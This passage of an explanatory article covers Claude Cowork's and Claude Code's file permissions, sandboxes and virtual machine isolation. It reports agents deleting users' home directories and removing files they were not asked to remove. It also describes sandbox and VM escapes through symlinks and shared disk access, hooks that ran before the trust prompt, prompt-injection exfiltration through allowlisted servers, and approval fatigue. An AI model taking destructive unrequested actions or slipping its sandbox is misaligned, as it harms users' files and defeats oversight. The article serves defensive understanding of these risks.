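# Claude Cowork's write access to user files: permissions, risks and comparison with Claude Code

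## What Cowork is and what write access allows

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for office work from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running commands or editing files. Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, an early version for paying users to try, and has changed it several times since. The user describes a result, such as a tidy folder or an expense report made from receipts, and Claude works towards it with the files in folders the user has opened to it, called connected folders. Cowork has write access to these folders, which means it can create, change, overwrite, move and delete files as well as read them.

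Cowork shares its foundations with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic said that programmers had soon begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides programming, and it offered Cowork as a simpler way for other people to do the same. Cowork's users do not need a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Most office workers cannot read a command that an agent wants to run and predict its effect, as a programmer usually can.

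### How it differs from a chatbot

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet normally uploads it. The chatbot works on a copy, so a bad result wastes some time but leaves the original unchanged. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the code Claude runs on claude.ai, the company's chat site, executes on Anthropic's servers in a file system that lasts for one session, and it cannot access the files on the user's computer.

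On a desktop computer, Cowork lets Claude read and write files directly in a connected folder, without uploads. When Claude edits a spreadsheet there, it changes the user's own file, which may be the only copy. Anthropic's January 2026 tutorial, *Cowork, a research preview*, recommended Cowork for jobs where "the work lives in your files" and ordinary chat for quick or exploratory conversation.

The interface no longer separates chat from Cowork so clearly. According to Anthropic's help page *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the company was introducing a version that merges the two as of 24 November 2026. According to its product page, *Claude Cowork*, every conversation starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them. A user who wants to know whether Claude can alter local files should therefore check which folders they have connected and whether they have switched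 on computer use, a separate feature in which Claude operates the mouse and keyboard.

### From a request to changed files

Anthropic suggests requests to new users such as "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date." After the user connects the folder, Claude lists its contents and makes a plan, splitting the job into parts if it is large. It then runs commands and shows its progress.

A command is a short written instruction to the computer. `mkdir Documents` makes a folder named Documents, and `mv "file (1).pdf" Documents/` moves a file into it. Apple's *Manage files in Terminal on Mac* includes an example of a single `mv` command that moves a file out of Downloads and renames it. A short script can repeat such a command for hundreds of files within seconds. In January 2026, Cowork's commands ran on the user's own computer. By November, they ran on Anthropic's servers, and Claude reached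 the connected folder through the desktop app. In both arrangements, Claude changes the real folder on the user's disk.

Wondering About AI's newsletter article *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files in my Downloads* describes such a job in detail, from Cowork's first months. The writer picked the folder in a dialog box, and Claude counted its contents by type, including 805 PNG images, 290 PDFs and 149 videos. It proposed 11 main folders, waited for approval, and then moved the files by extension, hundreds at a time. It then suggested subfolders. At the writer's request, it also read files with names like "bbbb.docx" and renamed 17 documents and 50 images. It asked for permission several times before deleting old installers. The writer spent about 20 minutes on the job and was pleased, but judged only about 70% of the suggested names accurate. If that share held for all 67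 renamed files, about 20 got inaccurate names.

Claude can delete files during a job like this without being asked. In Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a worked example for new users, the user asks Claude to sort scattered files by their contents. Claude puts more than 180 items into five folders. It also deletes four empty folders, along with three empty files that it considers junk. Nobody would miss these, but Claude decided they were junk, and Anthropic advises users on the same page to state clearly what they want to keep.

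### Which changes a user can undo

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely*, from the same period as the page above, divides Claude's tools into read tools and write tools and notes that write tools carry more risk. "Write" covers operations that differ greatly in how easily a user can restore a folder to its earlier state.

| Operation | In the Downloads example | Can an ordinary user undo it? |
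|---|---|---|
| Reading | Claude opens "bbbb.docx" to learn what it is | The file is unchanged, but nobody can take back what the model has read |
| Creating | New folders, a written summary | Yes, by deleting them |
| Editing | Claude corrects a column in a spreadsheet | Only with an earlier version or a backup |
| Overwriting | A file replaces another of the same name | Only with an earlier version or a backup |
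| Moving or renaming | "file (1).pdf" becomes "Documents/invoice.pdf" | Yes, if someone knows the old name and place |
| Deleting to the Trash | An old installer goes to the Trash | Yes, until someone empties the Trash |
| Permanent deletion | A command removes the installer outright | Only with a backup, or sometimes with specialist tools |

Read access also carries risk because, as of November 2026, Anthropic's servers process the local files that Claude opens in a Cowork session. Anthropic advises users to keep financial documents, credentials and personal records where Claude can't access them.

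Moving a file doesn't change its contents. Within one disk, a move is ordinarily just a change of name, according to the manual for GNU's *mv*, a widely used version of the command. One file is easy to put back, but putting back 2,000 requires a list of where each one was. Finder, the Mac's file browser, cannot supply that list because its Undo command covers only its own actions. A commenter on the newsletter's account complained that Claude could not roll back a reorganization. This is one person's unchecked report, but the difficulty is plausible, and a user can reduce it by having Claude record every old name and location before it starts.

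The same command can destroy a file, because by default `mv` replaces any file of the same name at the destination. Scripting OS X's *Terminal Primer* (2017), an introduction to the Mac's command line, warns that `mv` and the copying command `cp` do this without asking and that the user cannot retrieve the old file. If Claude renames photos by date and gives two pictures from 14 March the same name, the second replaces the first, even though no step in the plan mentioned deletion. `mv` has options to request confirmation before replacing a file, leave the existing file in place, or keep a backup of it. Whether a job is safe depends on whether Claude used one of these options or checked for duplicate names beforehand.

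Edits can also be hard to reverse. The undo button in Word or Excel reverses only changes made in that program during the current session, not changes that another program saved to the disk. Claude Code has a rewind function for such cases, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it restores only files that Claude edited directly. It does not undo changes made by shell commands, such as moves or deletions.

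### Why a deleted file may not be in the Trash

When a Mac user deletes a file in Finder, Finder moves it into a hidden folder named `.Trash`, where it stays until the user empties the Trash. The terminal command `rm`, short for "remove", skips that step. Red Hat's *What happens when you delete a file in Linux?* explains that `rm` makes the operating system "unlink" the file, which removes its name from the folder. If the file has no other name and no program has it open, the system then frees its space for new data. The Windows command `del` likewise bypasses the Recycle Bin, and Microsoft's *del* page warns that users cannot retrieve a file deleted with this command.

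Permanent deletion here means any removal that bypasses the Trash or Recycle Bin, though the data often survive for a while. Red Hat's engineer recovered a test file by reading the raw disk, but he had recorded the file's exact location beforehand. GNU's manual for `rm` includes a warning, meant for people who want their data destroyed, that recovery is usually possible. An office worker who loses a folder of contracts won't have recorded its location on the disk and will need specialist tools, and new files may already have overwritten the data.

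By November 2026, Cowork required the user to select "Allow" before Claude could permanently delete files. Anthropic's two help pages describing this rule do not mention overwriting, which can be just as harmful to the user.

### Why a synced folder is not a backup

iCloud and OneDrive keep a folder identical on several devices by repeating every change, so a copy there may not keep files as safe as many people assume. Apple's *iCloud User Guide* lists adding, renaming and deleting a file among the changes that automatically appear on all of a user's devices. On a Mac, the Desktop and Documents folders can be part of iCloud Drive, so an agent that tidies Documents may also change the files on the user's phone and second computer.

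Both services keep deleted files for a limited time. iCloud Drive holds them in a Recently Deleted folder for 30 days, according to Apple's *Add your Desktop and Documents files to iCloud Drive*, and OneDrive empties its recycle bin after 30 days for personal accounts, according to Microsoft's *What happens when you delete files in the cloud*. This helps a user who notices the loss quickly, but someone who doesn't look for last year's tax return until the next one is due will probably be too late.

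A backup protects a file only if whatever damages the original can't also damage the backup. James L's *Offline backups in an online world*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2019, gives the common rule of keeping at least three copies, on two devices, with one in another place. It adds that at least one backup should be offline at any given time. The advice was about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and any backup drives it can find, but it applies equally to an agent that damages files by accident. If a backup drive is plugged in and inside a connected folder, the agent can change or delete the backups just as it can any other files there.

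### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers sort the risks of agents into three types: user misuse (including carelessness), model misbehavior, and outside attacks. Any of the three can cause a user to lose a file, but they call for different precautions.

The simplest risk is a careless or unclear request. "Clean up my Downloads folder" might mean sorting the files or deleting most of them. A user who asks Claude to "delete the duplicates" may not remember that two files with the same name hold different drafts of a contract. Claude can follow a request exactly and still destroy something the user wanted. More specific requests help, as does asking Claude to list the files it would delete before it deletes any.

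The model can also get a clear request wrong. One prompt in Anthropic's tutorial asks Claude to find identical photos that the user can delete. If Claude deletes them itself, or counts two similar photos as identical, the mistake is the model's. Better models do not remove this risk. Anthropic's engineers write that weaker models more often misread a situation, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions. It is hard to separate errors caused by a vague request from the model's own misreadings, because every request leaves something for the model to fill in.

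In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. Anthropic gives the example of Claude summarizing a user's email when one message contains an order to transfer $1,000 to the sender's account. Such an attack can work only if Claude reads material from outside the sources the user trusts and can take actions that harm the user. A Downloads folder meets the first condition almost by definition, since its files come from elsewhere, and write access meets the second. The folder may also contain something worth stealing. In the newsletter's account, Claude found files with login credentials among the spreadsheets and warned the writer to move them somewhere safer.

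### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Software can restrain an agent by asking the user for permission or by limiting what the agent can access. A permission prompt stops the agent until the user allows or denies an action, but it protects only users who understand that action. Anthropic's engineers give the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which permanently deletes every file in a folder and its subfolders whose name ends in ".tmp". With `*` in place of `*.tmp`, the command deletes every file in those folders. Claude Code could rely on permission prompts at first because its typical user reads commands at work. The engineers did not expect office workers to understand such commands, and wanted a boundary for Cowork that does not depend on anyone's judgment.

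That boundary is a sandbox, an enforced limit on which files and network addresses a program can reach. A virtual machine is a strong kind of sandbox. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running inside the real one. By default it contains none of the user's files, so the software mounts a folder for the agent to work on. Mounting makes a folder on the real computer visible inside the virtual machine, and any changes made there apply to the real files. Anthropic lists three ways Cowork can mount a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion.

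A sandbox works the same way whether a problem starts with the user, the model or an attacker, because it does not depend on anyone recognizing the problem. If the user has connected only Downloads, a destructive command inside the virtual machine cannot affect photos in another folder. The sandbox does not protect the files in Downloads, and Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that a compromised Claude could damage anything the user has mounted.

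## How Claude Code asked for permission before Cowork

According to Anthropic, the launch version of Claude Code let Claude read files freely but required the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command (an instruction normally typed into a terminal) or use the network. Anthropic's early guide for programmers, *Claude Code*, calls this default "deliberately conservative".

The permission prompt for a shell command shows what Claude is about to do. An example in Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 contains a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for it, or refuse. According to Anthropic's documentation, the choice to stop further prompts is permanent for a shell command within one project, but expires at the end of the session for file edits.

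Anthropic's early guide suggested skipping the permission prompts for actions the user knows to be safe and for risky actions that are easy to undo, such as file edits and Git commits. Git records successive versions of a project, and a commit is one saved version. A programmer who has committed a file can restore it after a bad edit, but few office workers keep such a history of their spreadsheets.

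### Why Anthropic left the decision to programmers

Anthropic's engineers relied on developers being used to reading commands at work. Developers also already take comparable risks without an agent, since several times a week they run `npm install`, which installs other people's code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that people can test software, compare versions and review it before release. These checks help with bad code, but they don't help much with a bad deletion, because a test that reveals a missing file cannot restore it.

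The design required programmers to keep reading the prompts as well as to be able to judge the commands, and getting them to keep reading soon became a problem.

### What the approval figures show

Users who see many permission prompts tend to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's engineers write that it appeared within weeks and that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most prompts, put the share at 97%.

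A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. If 95 of every 100 requests deserve approval, a user who reads every prompt carefully will approve 95, and one who never reads them will approve 100. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so we can't tell from this difference how many dangerous commands they overlook.

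An experiment Anthropic reported in the same article comes closer to measuring this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment without telling them which behavior it was studying. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

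The testers should have refused all of these commands, so every approval was a mistake. Two reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to ordinary work are that the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and that Anthropic was using the result to justify a product change. The stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so they don't explain the decline during it. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the beginning.

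Experienced users rely less on permission prompts. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

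Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also names two other possible causes: experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and new users approve each step partly because the default settings require it. The reasons for interrupting suggest that danger was seldom the main concern. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted into categories, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

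A user who notices a wrong edit can stop Claude and have the edit reversed, but a permanent deletion may finish before the user presses Escape.

### A sandbox to reduce the number of prompts

In autumn 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reported that the sandbox set boundaries in advance and let Claude work within them with fewer permission prompts. The sandbox uses security features of the operating system, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and its limits also apply to any program that Claude's commands start.

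According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2025, sandboxed commands could write only in the folder where the user had started Claude Code and in its subfolders, but they could read almost the entire computer. They could contact only internet domains the user had approved, and a request for a new domain brought up a prompt. Users had to turn on the sandbox by typing `/sandbox`, and it did not yet work on Windows.

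The limits on file and network access depend on each other. If a command can read the whole disk and contact any server, an attacker who takes control of Claude can send out the user's login keys. If a command can write anywhere, the attacker can alter system files to regain network access. Anthropic warned that even with both limits in place, approving a broad domain such as github.com could allow stolen data to be sent out.

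Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A user who would have seen 100 prompts now sees 16. At the earlier approval rate, that user would have approved 93 of the original 100 and refused 7. What happens to the 7 depends on which prompts disappeared, and Anthropic gives no breakdown:

| | Prompts | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sandbox | 100 | 93 | 7 |
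| With it, if it removes both kinds in proportion | 16 | about 15 | about 1 |
| With it, if it removes only prompts the user would have approved | 16 | 9 | 7 |

The last case would be much better for users' attention, because nearly half of the remaining prompts would call for a refusal. If the sandbox removes the same proportion of prompts users would approve and prompts they would refuse, users see fewer prompts but get just as used to clicking "Yes". They also lose the chance to stop about six actions they would have refused, although the sandbox limits the damage those actions can do.

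Claude can still overwrite or delete files in the working folder, largely without interruption. A process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it, and Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command to run without the sandbox.

### The option to skip every prompt

Claude Code also let users turn off the prompts with an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic's early guide described this under the heading "Safe YOLO mode" (YOLO stands for "you only live once"). The guide warned that letting Claude run arbitrary commands could cause data loss, system damage or data theft. It advised using the option in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) without internet access. The option also worked outside a container, without that protection.

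In a talk in autumn 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, described the appeal of Claude Code's YOLO mode but told his audience never to use it. In the default mode, he had to watch Claude constantly and approve an action every few steps. In YOLO mode, he could leave it with a hard problem and do something else, which he said felt like "a completely different product".

Programmers disagreed about how burdensome the prompts were. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one complained of having to approve something every 3 to 15 seconds. Another approved every command and still found Claude much faster than working alone.

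By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Many other users had weakened the prompts through allow rules, which exempt chosen commands. Some of these rules were broader than they looked. For example, a rule that lets Claude run any Python program without asking also lets it delete files, because a Python program can do that. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

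### The deleted home directory of December 2025

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped a Mac. According to Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the user had asked Claude to clean up packages in an old repository, which is a project folder with its version history. Claude ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

`rm -rf` deletes each item listed after it. The first three are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, is the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds documents, settings and most other personal files. The `r` makes `rm` delete folders with all their contents, and the `f` makes it do so without confirmation. Docker lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders among the losses, along with the Mac's store of passwords.

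Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation, given after it read the log, that Claude Code had "accidentally included" the home directory. This identifies the destructive part of the command but not why Claude wrote it. The rest of the story depends on the user's account, which some commenters on Hacker News thought was invented. Another commenter quoted the user as saying they had not had trouble with "yolo mode" before. If so, the user had turned off the permission prompts, and Claude Code ran the command without asking.

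A prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the deletion, but only if they had read past three harmless names to the two characters at the end. The sandbox would have been more reliable because it blocks writing outside the working folder, and most of the home directory is outside that folder. It would not have protected the repository if that was the working folder. Anthropic later added a safeguard for this kind of command. According to its documentation, no allow rule can approve an `rm` command aimed at a path Anthropic classes as critical.

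Docker, which sells its own sandbox and so has an interest in making such accidents look common, describes two earlier reports of similar losses. Both reports help show how a permission prompt can fail. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had started deleting files from the root of the file system on a computer running Linux under Windows. He lost every file his account owned, although he had not used the option to skip permissions. According to Docker, Claude Code failed to detect how much the command would delete before he approved it.

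In the other case, from November, Claude had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced `~` with the home directory's path. Someone who knew about the stray folder could have read the full command and still approved it.

### Project settings that took effect too early

A permission prompt also fails if the action happens before the prompt appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

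Programmers often download other people's repositories, for instance to review a proposed change. When they start Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it asks whether they trust that folder. But a repository can contain its own settings for Claude Code, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. Claude Code read these settings at startup, before asking about trust. An attacker could put a hook in a repository that would run on a reviewer's computer before the reviewer could answer "No". The attack did not require the model to make a mistake, and reading the prompts carefully did not prevent it.

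Public security records describe flaws of the same kind. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), published in October by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates one of them 8.7 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could exploit it only if the user started Claude Code in an untrusted folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), from November, concerns Yarn, a tool that installs code packages. Claude Code ran Yarn to check its version before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and a project's Yarn settings could make that check run other code.

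Anthropic fixed the three flaws it described by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing a project's settings. Users with automatic updates received the fixes for the two flaws in the public records automatically. A related weakness surfaced in 2026. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*, a malicious repository could make Claude Code treat it as a folder the user had already trusted, so that Claude Code ran the repository's hooks without asking. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. Anthropic fixed the weakness in version 2.1.84.

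## The January 2026 design: chosen folders in a virtual machine

When Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, it already knew that many programmers approved Claude Code's permission prompts without reading them. For office workers, it began instead by limiting which files Claude could reach. The user chose a folder, and Claude worked in a virtual machine that contained that folder and almost nothing else from the user's computer.

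At first Cowork ran only on Macs and only for subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month (Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*). One commenter on Hacker News found the restriction to Max subscribers reassuring, because people who pay that much for an AI model are likely to be at least semi-technical. Anthropic lifted that restriction after four days, opening Cowork to Pro subscribers, who paid $20 a month, on 16 January. It added Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January and Windows users on 10 February.

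### Two promises about control

In its announcement, Anthropic promised that Claude "can't read or edit anything you don't give it explicit access to" and that it would "ask before taking any significant actions" so that the user could correct it.

Anthropic did not define "significant". Deleting a file might count, and so might renaming a thousand files or replacing a spreadsheet with a corrected version. The company also did not explain whether the app enforced this rule or Claude judged each case. Claude Code's rule at launch was clearer because it required approval for every file edit and shell command.

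In a tutorial later that month, Anthropic wrote in a paragraph about choosing folders that Cowork "asks permission before writing", which left unclear whether users would approve the folder once or each change separately. On the same page, Anthropic advised users to review Claude's approach and "then let it run".

The job on 2,200 downloaded files, described earlier, took roughly half a second per file, so Claude cannot have asked about each one. Claude did ask before deleting installers, but we can't tell whether it would also have asked before overwriting a file.

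The promise about access was more precise, and software could enforce it. The announcement left out how.

### How Willison found the virtual machine

Willison worked out most of the answer on launch day. He connected a folder of draft blog posts and asked Claude which ones were closest to ready. Cowork displayed the commands that Claude ran, and the first one searched this location:

`/sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts`

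A Mac doesn't keep a user's files there, and `mnt` is the usual Linux abbreviation for "mount". Willison concluded that Anthropic was mounting his folder in an isolated environment, and that Claude should therefore be unable to access anything outside it.

He then had Claude Code examine the Claude app installed on his Mac. It found that the app used `VZVirtualMachine`, part of Apple's software for running virtual machines, to download and start its own copy of Linux. This was stronger isolation than the file sandbox he had first suspected. The next day he asked Cowork to describe its environment, and he published the answer as *Linux Container Environment Report* (2026) under his username, simonw.

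Claude wrote both descriptions, so they need checking, and one detail looks wrong. The diagram in the second description shows a smaller sandbox around the virtual machine, and a reader asked whether it should be inside instead. The main finding, that Cowork ran in a virtual machine, is well supported. Hacker News commenter btucker examined the app independently, also with Claude Code, and found the same virtual machine with the smaller sandbox inside it. In the same discussion, Felix Rieseberg, the Anthropic engineer in charge of Cowork, confirmed that it ran in "a full virtual machine with only user-selected folders mounted in".

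Anthropic published a detailed description in May 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed it, having often complained that sandboxes are too poorly documented for users to know how far to trust them.

### What happened when a session started

These descriptions agree on the main steps of the original design:

1. **The app started the virtual machine.** It used a downloaded disk image containing Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. The virtual machine had its own kernel (the core of an operating system), its own files and its own list of running programs. On Willison's Mac it had four processor cores, 3.8 GB of memory and a 10 GB system disk.
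2. **The app mounted the user's folder.** It also mounted `.claude`, a folder for Claude's settings. According to Anthropic's engineers, nothing else on the user's computer was visible from inside. Willison's report also lists folders for uploaded files and for skills, which are instructions for jobs such as making slides.
3. **The app started the agent inside the virtual machine.** The agent was a copy of Claude Code. It sent the conversation to the Claude model on Anthropic's servers and ran the commands that the model requested, using an ordinary Linux account without administrator rights.
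4. **Passwords stayed outside.** The user's login details remained in the Mac's keychain, its protected store for passwords. The virtual machine received only a temporary token, a credential with limited rights for that session.
5. **A network allowlist limited traffic.** Programs in the virtual machine had no direct connection to the internet. They passed their requests to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic, and it let through only requests to approved addresses.

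The security company Pluto Security later examined Cowork's logs and found that the app mounted `/Users/username/Desktop` as `/sessions/<name>/mnt/Desktop` after the user had approved access to the Desktop.

The keychain does not protect passwords that the user has saved in an ordinary file in a connected folder.

An Anthropic engineer explained on launch day that the allowlist was the one already set for the user's account on claude.ai, and that users could add to it. A commenter tested it with a few of their own websites, and neither `curl`, a common download command, nor Claude's tool for fetching web pages reached them. The allowlist still had a serious gap because it included Anthropic's own servers. Willison reported that, by 14 January, researchers had shown how an attacker could use those servers to steal files.

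Anthropic added further barriers inside the virtual machine, including bubblewrap, which Claude Code also uses for its sandbox on Linux, and a filter that blocked certain requests from programs to the kernel. Anthropic's engineers count six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they should keep working even if Claude gains full administrator rights inside the machine.

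The Windows version used Microsoft's equivalent of Apple's virtualization software. A user examined it in February and commented under simonw's report that they had found no sign of bubblewrap. If that is right, the Windows version relied more on the virtual machine itself, although Anthropic advertised "full feature parity" with the Mac.

### A delete command inside the virtual machine

To test this design, suppose a user named Ana has connected her Downloads folder and Claude runs `rm -rf ~/`, the destructive part of the command that reportedly wiped a Mac in December 2025.

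On Ana's Mac, `~/` would mean `/Users/ana/`, which holds her documents, photos and settings. Inside the virtual machine, it means the home directory of the session's Linux account, such as `/sessions/brave-loving-maxwell/`. Her documents and photos have no path there, so `rm` cannot delete them. But this directory contains `mnt`, which contains Downloads, so `rm` works down through the folders and deletes the real files in Downloads.

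| Ana's files | Path inside the virtual machine | After `rm -rf ~/` |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | `~/mnt/Downloads` | Permanently deleted |
| Claude's settings folder | `~/mnt/.claude` | Deleted, if the app mounted it with write access |
| Documents, photos and the rest of the disk | None | Unchanged |
| Passwords in the keychain | None | Unchanged |

A command aimed at the entire virtual machine would not do Ana much more harm, because the session's account doesn't have permission to delete most of the Linux system and the app can download another copy.

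Ana has lost one folder instead of nearly all her files, but how much that folder held depends on which one she chose. If she had connected Documents to get help with one contract, the same command would have deleted every document in it. A user can limit the damage by making a new folder for each job and copying in only the files Claude needs.

The protection also depends on the agent being unable to escape the virtual machine. In July 2026, researchers found a way to escape it on the Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that an agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine could access the user's other files through a shared connection to the Mac's disk.

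Anthropic could also have protected the connected folder by giving Claude a copy and applying the changes only after the user accepted them. On launch day, a commenter asked Rieseberg whether Cowork copied folders when it mounted them, so that users could return to the original version. Cowork did not make such copies. Another commenter complained that it took no snapshots (records of a disk's state at a given moment), although macOS can make them. Others suggested Git and were told that it handles many office file formats inefficiently.

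Working on a copy has disadvantages too. Copying a folder of videos can take a long time and a lot of disk space, and the user would still have to check hundreds of changes before accepting them. But the user could have rejected a bad deletion without losing the original files.

### Why path checks must resolve symbolic links first

To keep Claude in a folder, software has to check whether a path lies inside that folder, and symbolic links complicate the check. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder. A program that opens the link normally gets the target instead.

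Suppose Ana's Downloads folder contains a link called `old`, which points to `/Users/ana/Documents`. A program on her Mac receives a request to change this file:

`/Users/ana/Downloads/old/contract.docx`

The path begins with `/Users/ana/Downloads/`, so a program that compares only the text will allow the change. But the file is really in Documents, which Ana has not connected. The program should first resolve the link, meaning that it replaces `old` with the place it points to:

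`/Users/ana/Documents/contract.docx`

Anthropic's engineers warn that a link inside an approved folder can lead outside it if a program checks the path before resolving the link. If the program resolves the link first, the check correctly shows that the target is outside the folder, and the program refuses access.

The link is less dangerous to follow from inside the virtual machine, because Linux looks for `/Users/ana/Documents` on the virtual machine's own disk, where no such folder exists. The risk comes from programs running directly on the Mac, such as the app when it decides which folder to mount. Companies can restrict employees to an approved list of folders, and the check against that list also needs to resolve links.

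Programmers make this mistake often. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a catalogue of types of security flaw, links 327 known vulnerabilities to it, including one in Claude Code. According to Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a command inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a link that pointed outside the working folder. Claude Code itself ran outside the sandbox, so when it later wrote to a path containing that link, it changed a file the sandboxed command could not have written to. An attacker would first have needed to plant instructions in something Claude read. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64, according to GCVE.

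That attack needs one program inside the sandbox to make the link and another outside to follow it. In Cowork's original design, the agent ran inside the virtual machine along with its commands, so a link could not redirect the agent's own writes in this way. Anthropic later moved the agent out of the virtual machine. Path checks then became more important because, according to Anthropic's documentation of that version, the agent read and wrote connected files directly on the user's computer.

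### Why Anthropic wanted a fixed boundary

Anthropic's engineers argue that the strength of a sandbox should match the user's ability to supervise the agent. They write that the boundary should be "absolute and always-on" if typical users can't judge whether a shell command deserves an exception.

Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, Cowork's virtual machine was on from the start, and the original design had no way to grant exceptions. Even if an instruction hidden in a document fooled Claude and Ana approved every request she saw, no shell command could run on her Mac outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine also hid files the user had not connected, while Claude Code's sandbox left most such files readable.

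Rieseberg gave a more practical explanation in *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, a Latent Space podcast interview. Claude often needs to install software to finish a job. On a lawyer's own computer, it might have to ask the lawyer for permission to install Homebrew, a tool programmers use to install software, and the lawyer would have no good way to weigh the consequences. In a virtual machine, Claude can install what it needs without asking, and the software stays inside the virtual machine.

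The virtual machine was meant to make Claude both safer and more effective. Rieseberg said that an ordinary office laptop probably lacks Python and Node.js, which run programs, and that Claude is much less effective without them. The virtual machine gives Claude both tools on any supported computer, even if the employer forbids employees to install anything.

He also doubted that asking for approval works for anyone in the long run. He said that once an agent becomes part of their routine, people either lack the skill to judge a script or don't read it. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which supports his claim that people don't read the scripts.

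Because the boundary is fixed, office workers answer one question they can understand, whether Claude may use a folder, instead of many technical ones. This is an advantage, but they still have to remember what is in the folder and realize that Claude could delete any of it. The question can also become routine. In Pluto Security's tests of a later version, Claude asked for folder access five times in a single session.

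The virtual machine took up disk space and made Cowork slower to start. Rieseberg's interviewer estimated the wait at up to 30 seconds, which Rieseberg thought was too high. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work. On launch day, one user's app froze while displaying "Starting Claude's workspace", and he could open it again only after deleting the virtual machine's files.

Company security teams complained that the software many employers use to detect suspicious activity on staff computers could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that kept Claude away from the rest of the computer also hid Claude's commands from these teams. Anthropic responded by letting administrators export records of Cowork's activity, which they could examine only after the event.

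## The warnings given at launch

Anthropic launched Cowork with warnings that Claude might destroy files and that attackers might try to take control of it. Both warnings appeared in the announcement under the heading "Stay in control", straight after the promises about folder access and asking first.

Anthropic wrote that Claude could delete local files or take other "potentially destructive actions", but only "if it's instructed to". It added that Claude sometimes misreads instructions, and advised users to give "very clear guidance" about such actions.

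The condition "if it's instructed to" understates the danger. An agent can misread a request and delete files when the user wanted something else, so a user who never asks Claude to delete anything could wrongly conclude that their files are safe. In Anthropic's worked example of a tidied desktop, Claude deleted three files and four folders that nobody had told it to delete. The ambiguity carried over into the press. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Claude Cowork* begins with a warning that the system "might choose to delete your files", but later reports that Claude would delete a file only if instructed.

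The second danger was prompt injection, which Anthropic described as attempts to change Claude's plans through content it might find online. The company said it had built "sophisticated defenses" but that the whole industry was still working out how to make agents safe. In the Fortune article *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent that could threaten dozens*, Nolan (2026) took this as an acknowledgement that Cowork was still vulnerable.

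The phrase "on the internet" leaves out files already on the user's disk. In the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's announcement, one commenter pointed out that an attacker could hide instructions as white text in a PDF of tax guidance or in a document posted to a homeowners' group. The commenter added that people have learned to be suspicious of unknown programs but are less wary of documents.

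### The precautions on the help page

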